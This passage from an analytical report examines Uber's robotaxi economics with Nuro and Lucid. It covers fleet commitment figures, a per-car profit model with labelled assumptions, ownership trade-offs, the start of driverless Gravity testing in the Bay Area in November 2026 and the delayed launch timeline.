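Uber also wrote in its August remarks that its partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years, a much-quoted figure. This wording suggests that other companies are responsible for the cars, but Krishnamurthy mentioned the same figure while explaining how Uber uses its own money to support carmakers.

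The official transcript marks a word as inaudible where he describes those commitments. Longport's *UBER (Trans)*, an investors' summary of the call, gives the term as "take-or-pay". If that is right, Uber could have to pay for cars even if it doesn't take them. The Lucid contract is looser, because several conditions can release Uber from its minimum purchase.

The Next Web took the 120,000 figure from the *Financial Times* and reported that Uber hoped to have that many driverless vehicles in 15 or more cities. That combines two numbers with different dates, because Uber was aiming for 15 cities by the end of 2026 and nobody expected 120,000 vehicles by then.

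In November, Khosrowshahi gave a far lower forecast of about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, ABC Bourse reported. Those numbers cover all of Uber's partners, including Waymo, which owns its cars, so Uber's own fleet will be smaller.

Even 2,000 cars would be less than 2% of the 120,000. In April, S&P Global reported that Uber intended to have 100,000 by 2027, fifty times Khosrowshahi's November forecast. His forecast is the better guide to the next year or so, since it is recent and Uber will soon be judged on it. The 120,000 is a total of promises, many of which depend on unbuilt cars and on software that cannot yet drive them unsupervised.

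### What one car might earn

Uber has not published the costs or earnings of a single robotaxi, but a rough calculation shows what they depend on:

*Yearly result = (trips per day × days in service × net fare) − (car + charging + cleaning + repairs + insurance + remote staff + Nuro's fee)*

The net fare here is what remains of a passenger's payment after taxes, tolls, discounts, card charges and the cost of running the app.

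Only two of the inputs below come from the companies. One is the number of trips a day, which the example sets at 25. In AllMind's *Q2 2026 Uber Technologies Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi gave a range of the mid-20s to the low 30s and called it "quite substantial in terms of the needed monetization". The other is $81,750, the starting price of a Gravity for private buyers. The robotaxi's price is secret. Khosrowshahi put the car in the "$70,000, $80,000 range" on the call but didn't make clear whether that included Nuro's equipment.

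| Item | Inputs | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Net fares | 25 trips a day (reported), 330 days (assumed), $12 a trip (assumed) | $99,000 |
| Car | $81,750 (consumer price) plus $15,000 of self-driving equipment (assumed); five-year life and no resale value (assumed); 8% interest on half the total, the average balance (assumed) | −$23,220 |
| Charging | 8 miles a trip, 3 of them empty (assumed); 3 miles per kilowatt-hour at 20 cents (assumed) | −$4,400 |
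| Cleaning and depot | $25 a day (assumed) | −$8,250 |
| Repairs and tyres | 10 cents a mile (assumed) | −$6,600 |
| Insurance | Flat yearly sum (assumed) | −$12,000 |
| Remote staff | One person on duty per 20 cars, day and night, at $30 an hour (assumed) | −$11,880 |
| Nuro's fee | 15% of net fares (assumed) | −$14,850 |
| **Result** | | **$17,800** |

The car makes money on these assumptions, but several of them are little better than guesses. Nuro's fee is the least certain. It might include remote assistance, since Nuro's own staff watch the cars, or Nuro might charge by the mile.

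The $17,800 profit also overstates what Uber gains by owning the car, because Uber would earn something if human drivers made the same trips. In the second quarter, its ride-hailing business had an operating profit of 7.6% of gross bookings, which are roughly the total that passengers paid. On a $15 fare before deductions, that is $1.14, or about $9,400 for the 8,250 trips in the example. Owning the car would therefore add about $8,400 a year, for an outlay of nearly $97,000. This comparison is approximate, because the 7.6% is a worldwide average and robotaxis might attract trips that Uber would not otherwise have had.

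### Fewer trips or a dearer car

The result depends heavily on how busy the car is, because more than two-thirds of the costs don't change with the number of trips. The next table varies only the number of trips and the price of the car. Charging, repairs and Nuro's fee rise and fall with the number of trips.

| Cost of car and equipment | 18 trips a day | 25 trips a day | 32 trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
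| $75,000 | $2,500 | $23,000 | $43,500 |
| $96,750 | −$2,700 | $17,800 | $38,300 |
| $181,750 | −$23,100 | −$2,600 | $17,900 |

Waymo's published totals imply an average of roughly 18 trips a day per car across its whole fleet. The car in the example would lose money at that level, since it needs about 19 trips a day to break even and about 22 before it earns Uber more than a human driver would. The reported range is above both thresholds, though its low end is not far above 22.

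The $75,000 row uses the middle of Khosrowshahi's range and assumes that this figure includes the equipment. The last row adds a $100,000 driving system to the consumer price. Chapin of Nuro said ride-hailing could not be profitable at that cost. In this example, it is unprofitable at 25 trips a day but profitable at 32. Each extra $10,000 on the price lowers the yearly result by $2,400.

Fares affect the owner's profit more than the car's price does. Each $1 drop in the net fare costs the owner about $7,000 a year, so a drop of just over $2.50 would eliminate the profit at 25 trips. A drop that size could easily happen in a city where Uber and Waymo compete on price.

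Another weak point in the example is its assumption that the car will last five years, covering 66,000 miles a year and 330,000 in total. If the car wore out or newer sensors made it obsolete after three years, the yearly profit would fall to about $4,900.

Utilisation also has a limit. An eight-mile trip at an average of 15 mph takes 32 minutes, so 25 trips a day take more than 13 hours and 32 trips take about 17. At 32 trips, the remaining seven hours, some of them in the middle of the night, have to cover charging, cleaning and waiting for passengers. S&P Global points out that robotaxis cannot avoid driving empty between fares or periods of low demand, although Uber's data may help it manage both.

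A bigger fleet will probably make each car less busy. The first hundred robotaxis in a large city can take the most convenient trips, but cars added later have to take the trips that remain, and at quiet times there may be none. Khosrowshahi's figures come from small fleets, so they are weak evidence of how 120,000 cars would perform. In the example, a fleet of that size would earn about $2.1 billion a year at 25 trips per car per day and lose about $320 million at 18.

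### Why Uber might want to own the cars

Owning Gravitys gives Uber more control over its supply than using Waymo's cars, which Waymo can move to another app.

Uber is also unusually well placed to keep a robotaxi busy, because it already has the riders and can rely on human drivers when demand peaks. If utilisation determines whether a car is profitable, as in the example, the company with the most riders may be the best owner.

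Uber may not intend to keep the cars. In August 2025 Khosrowshahi said that once Uber had shown how much a car could earn in a day, "there will be plenty of financing to go around", from investors including private equity firms and banks (Kumaresan, 2025, *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*). Three months later Uber's finance chief at the time said the company would "lean in with our balance sheet early on" to establish the economics of the fleets, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. On this view, Uber buys the first few thousand cars because nobody else will take the risk, and later buyers pay for the rest.

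The plan is sensible if Uber can get outside financing. A year after Khosrowshahi's prediction, Uber was still "evaluating more efficient financing structures" and had named no lender for the Lucid cars. That is not surprising, since the cars had not yet carried any paying passengers.

### Why Uber might be better off without them

*Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), from the investment research firm Morningstar, describes "asset-light" partnerships as the most desirable way for Uber to take part in robotaxis. In these partnerships, Uber puts in little capital and another company owns the fleet. Uber has this kind of arrangement with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, so Waymo bears most of the loss if the cars stand idle or lose value.

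Szumski thinks Uber may not get what he would prefer, because Waymo's expansion without Uber makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself and carry them on its balance sheet. He also warns that if the driver shortage in some countries outside the United States lasts, Uber might have to add robotaxis faster than it would choose to, which could hurt the economics of each trip. The one-car example shows how that could happen. Without enough human drivers at peak times, Uber would need more robotaxis, and each would make fewer trips.

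Uber would still carry some of this risk if outside lenders financed the cars. A bank asked to finance several thousand Gravitys would have the same worries as Uber, including a small market for second-hand robotaxis and software that only Nuro can supply. It might insist that Uber guarantee a minimum income for each car or promise to buy the cars back. Uber would then tie up less of its own cash but still bear much of the loss if too few people rode. A fleet partner could ask for similar guarantees.

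Uber's results weaken the argument that it must own a fleet soon. Waymo has its own app in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, yet Uber reported that its market share there was higher than a year earlier, even in the districts where self-driving cars operate. Uber didn't publish the shares or explain how it measured them, and it had cut prices in the two Californian cities. Still, if Uber can hold its position against Waymo with human drivers, it can wait for cheaper cars.

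Buying a few thousand cars looks reasonable, mostly because of what Uber would learn. Two thousand at $96,750 each would cost about $194 million, less than 2% of Uber's yearly free cash flow, and lenders can't judge a business with no record. The case for Uber itself owning tens of thousands is much weaker, because it would have to keep replacing cars as they wear out and would be relying on utilisation figures from far smaller fleets.

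### The evidence that would decide it

The most useful figure would be average daily paid trips per robotaxi Uber owns, including those charging, under repair or waiting for work. Uber would need to report it for a whole year in a city with several hundred robotaxis. If that average were above the low 20s without heavy discounts, ownership would look much better than it does now. An average near 18 would support Szumski.

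Uber would also have to disclose the cars' running costs, especially insurance, remote staff and Nuro's fee. Krishnamurthy told analysts in August that Uber would explain the effect on its profits as it got closer to large-scale deployment. In November, according to ABC Bourse, he said the company applied demanding criteria to investments in self-driving, but he did not say what return a robotaxi has to earn.

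The terms lenders accept may be more revealing than anything Uber publishes. If an investor bought a few thousand Gravitys and relied only on their fares for repayment, that would be strong evidence that the cars make money, because the investor would have seen the cars' accounts and would lose its own money if they were unprofitable. If Uber guaranteed the payments, the deal would show only that the lender trusted Uber.

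## Testing without a driver and a later first launch, November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Nuro, Uber and Lucid announced that they had begun testing the Gravity on public roads with no safety operator. The first tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, four cities south of San Francisco. Employees will be among the first to ride in the driverless cars, and the companies plan to offer paid rides to the public in the first quarter of 2027, Kothari reported.

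The companies had promised to open the service in 2026.

### The missed date

Uber, Lucid and Nuro set the 2026 target in July 2025, before they had named a city. That October, Lucid wrote in a post quoted by TTNews that the Bay Area would come first and that the partners were "aiming to launch in late 2026". At CES in January, they still intended to carry customers before the end of the year, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). In August, they still planned to do so.

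Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, describes the delay as one quarter long. If the companies meet the new date, public rides will begin no more than three months after the old deadline.

Neither Faisal nor Kothari gives a reason for the delay. The most likely reason is that Nuro took longer than planned to get ready to remove the operator. It had held the permit for driverless tests since April but said in May that it wasn't quite ready to begin, according to TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch*. About seven months passed between the permit and the announcement of the first tests. By then only 37 days of 2026 remained, too few to finish the tests and obtain the permits for a paid service.

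### What Nuro did before removing the operator

Nuro had been running supervised tests in the Bay Area and Houston since December 2025 and had simulated driving on a large scale. It also tested the Gravity without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas. Faisal writes that those tests included encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations. A typical violation would be another driver pulling out when the Gravity has priority.

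On a closed course with no one in the driver's seat, engineers can see how the car drives by itself, and it can make mistakes without hurting anyone. Faisal does not say how many runs or failures there were.

With no driver to press the pedal, braking depends on Nuro's software and Lucid's brakes working together. According to GeekRadar, which draws on Lucid's own engineering account, the software sets a target rate of deceleration. The car then divides the braking between the electric motors, which recover energy as they slow it, and the hydraulic brakes. Sensors indicate how much braking force is available.

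Nuro therefore doesn't have to control the pressure in each brake line, but it relies on Lucid's hardware to deliver the braking it requests.

Without an operator in the car, passengers can no longer ask someone why it has stopped. A screen in the cabin shows the reason, such as a pedestrian on the crosswalk whom riders in the back might not see. Riders can also contact support or tell the car to pull over. The cabin holds up to six people, according to Just Auto, so a family or group of friends riding together may want different things. Employee rides should show whether the screen and the support line are enough.

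### Where the cars drive

All four cities are in Santa Clara County, one of the two counties in Nuro's driverless permit. Nuro is based in Mountain View and has made deliveries there and in Palo Alto, so it knows some of these streets well. Waymo already sells driverless rides in the same suburbs.

Maxwell reported that the companies plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027, but did not name them. Unless the DMV extends the permit area, the Bay Area launch will leave out San Francisco. Highway 101 runs through three of the four test cities, but the Gravity can't drive on it without an operator because of the 45 mph limit.

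The Bay Area gets most of its rain between November and March, when Nuro will be testing and then launching. Nuro will get practice on wet roads, but its permit allows driverless tests only in light rain, so storms will stop those tests on some days.

### How many cars have no operator

Kothari writes that the driverless tests include more than 100 Gravitys. Faisal gives a similar number, but for all the Gravitys Lucid has delivered for the whole programme. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, found no fleet size, trip count or distance for the driverless tests in the report it used.

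Faisal's reading is more plausible. Nuro had about 100 Gravitys in June, spread over California and Texas, and GeekRadar describes the Houston cars as still having operators. If the total is only slightly above 100, they can't all be driving around Palo Alto without a driver. Companies also tend to start driverless tests with a few cars. The number of driverless cars is unclear but probably well below 100.

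Kothari also reports that the cars in the new tests have better hardware and software than those in the previous phase, but he doesn't say what changed. The cars may be the "production validation" cars that Lucid was about to start building in June, or older cars that Nuro has refitted. If Nuro replaced important sensors or the computer, it would have to check how far the results from almost a year of supervised driving still apply.

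### The milestones so far

The November tests bear directly on Uber's remaining payments to Nuro. Roy's source had described four sets of targets in June:

| Target | Date given in June | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First few milestones, not named | Already met | Met, and Uber had released some money |
| Testing without a driver | Later in 2026 | Apparently met, by 24 November |
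| Carrying passengers in driverless cars | By the end of 2026 | Not yet announced, with less than four weeks left |
| Expanding the service | 2027 | Still ahead, and the service has yet to open |

The second target appears to have been met, but the contract may require more than a first test, such as a minimum number of cars or miles.

Only the passenger target is in doubt. Samarth Kejriwal, who runs Uber's self-driving business, said the companies were preparing for their first driverless passenger rides "in the coming months". That could include December, but he would probably have said so if the companies were confident of carrying passengers within five weeks. About four months passed between the first self-driving tests on public roads with safety operators in the cars and the first employee rides, which also had safety operators. The same interval would put the first driverless rides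 in late March.

Nuro could still technically meet the target with one short ride before New Year if the contract counts employees as passengers and sets no minimum number of trips. The payment would then give Nuro a reason to carry a passenger a few weeks earlier than its engineers would like. Its record so far is mildly reassuring, because it waited about seven months to use its driverless permit even though money depended on the tests. But that wait may not have cost it anything, since the tests still began within the year.

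Maxwell, Kothari and Faisal report no further payment from Uber. Faisal puts Uber's commitment at nearly $500 million, the same total as in June. Uber's fourth-quarter accounts may not show a December payment either.

### What must happen before paid rides in California

The November stories do not mention any permit beyond those Nuro held in May. Before the public can pay for a driverless ride, four things have to happen:

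- Nuro has to collect enough driverless test results to complete its safety case.
- The California DMV has to approve the Gravity for commercial use.
- The CPUC has to approve paid rides without an operator.
- Lucid has to finish checking the production robotaxi and start building it.

The first item depends heavily on the number of driverless cars. If California's new minimum of 50,000 driverless test miles already applies to Nuro, five cars each covering 100 miles a day from 24 November would reach it on 4 March, leaving less than four weeks of the quarter for the permits. Twenty cars at the same rate would reach it on 19 December.

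Fifty thousand miles should be enough to reveal common faults, such as stopping for no reason or choosing bad pickup spots, but not to measure the rate of serious crashes.

The permits could take up much of the remaining time. The CPUC took about four weeks to approve free, supervised rides, and it would probably review an application for paid driverless rides more closely because they carry more risk. The companies could save time by preparing their paperwork during the tests, and they may already have done so.

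Lucid's factory should not delay a small launch. At its third-quarter rate of about 32 cars a day, 100 robotaxis would equal roughly three days' output, and the factory has an idle shift. Final checks on the design are more likely to cause a delay. Lucid was aiming to start production in late 2026, but AiSeek lists the start of production among the steps still to come, after the employee rides.

A small service in a few suburbs could therefore launch in the first quarter, though the schedule has little slack. A launch as late as the end of March, with a few dozen cars and a waiting list, would still meet the companies' promise.

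### Crashes and other incidents

The November stories by Maxwell, Kothari, Faisal and GeekRadar mention no crash, recall or regulator's letter involving the Gravity robotaxis. This is weak evidence of a clean record, because all four are short reports on a company announcement, published within about a day of it, and the driverless tests had just begun.

About 100 cars testing around the clock for months would probably have had a few minor collisions, if only because other drivers ran into them. Such collisions rarely make the news, so state and federal crash records are a better guide than news coverage. California's new figures on hard braking and stuck vehicles are also useful, because a robotaxi can perform badly for a long time without hitting anything.

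### What the delay means for Houston

The companies said in June that Houston would open in mid-2027, but neither Maxwell nor Faisal repeats that date in their November coverage. Maxwell writes that Houston should be the next American market after the Bay Area in 2027, and Faisal writes that it will follow "later in 2027". The companies may have dropped the mid-2027 date, or the reporters may have shortened it.

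If the Bay Area service opens at the end of March and the Houston service still opens at the end of June, the gap between them shrinks from about six months to three. Three months is enough to fix an awkward pickup point or a confusing message on the screen, but it is a short time to learn how the cars wear, how often they need remote help and how well the seats hold up to passengers.

Much of the work in Houston doesn't have to wait for California. Uber can build its depot and chargers, and Nuro can continue its supervised tests. Nuro already appears to have the paperwork it needs in Texas. Improvements to the driving software should help in both cities, although engineers who are busy with the first launch will have less time for the second.

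Nuro still has to test the Gravity in Houston without an operator, and Texas law largely lets the company decide when to start. In the Bay Area, the companies are allowing between one and four months from the announcement of driverless tests to the public launch. On the same schedule, driverless tests in Houston would have to begin between late February and late May 2027 for the service to open by the end of June. Houston may need longer because it gets heavy rain and the Gravity will not have driven its streets without an operator before.

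A late start to production at Lucid could also force Uber to choose between sending the first robotaxis to Houston and using them to enlarge its California fleet. It would probably favour California, where the permits and depot staff would already be in place and a very small service would compare badly with Waymo's.

A small launch in Houston in the summer of 2027 is still possible, but a delay of a few months looks more likely. A delay could hold up Uber's last payments to Nuro if the expansion target in their contract refers to Houston.
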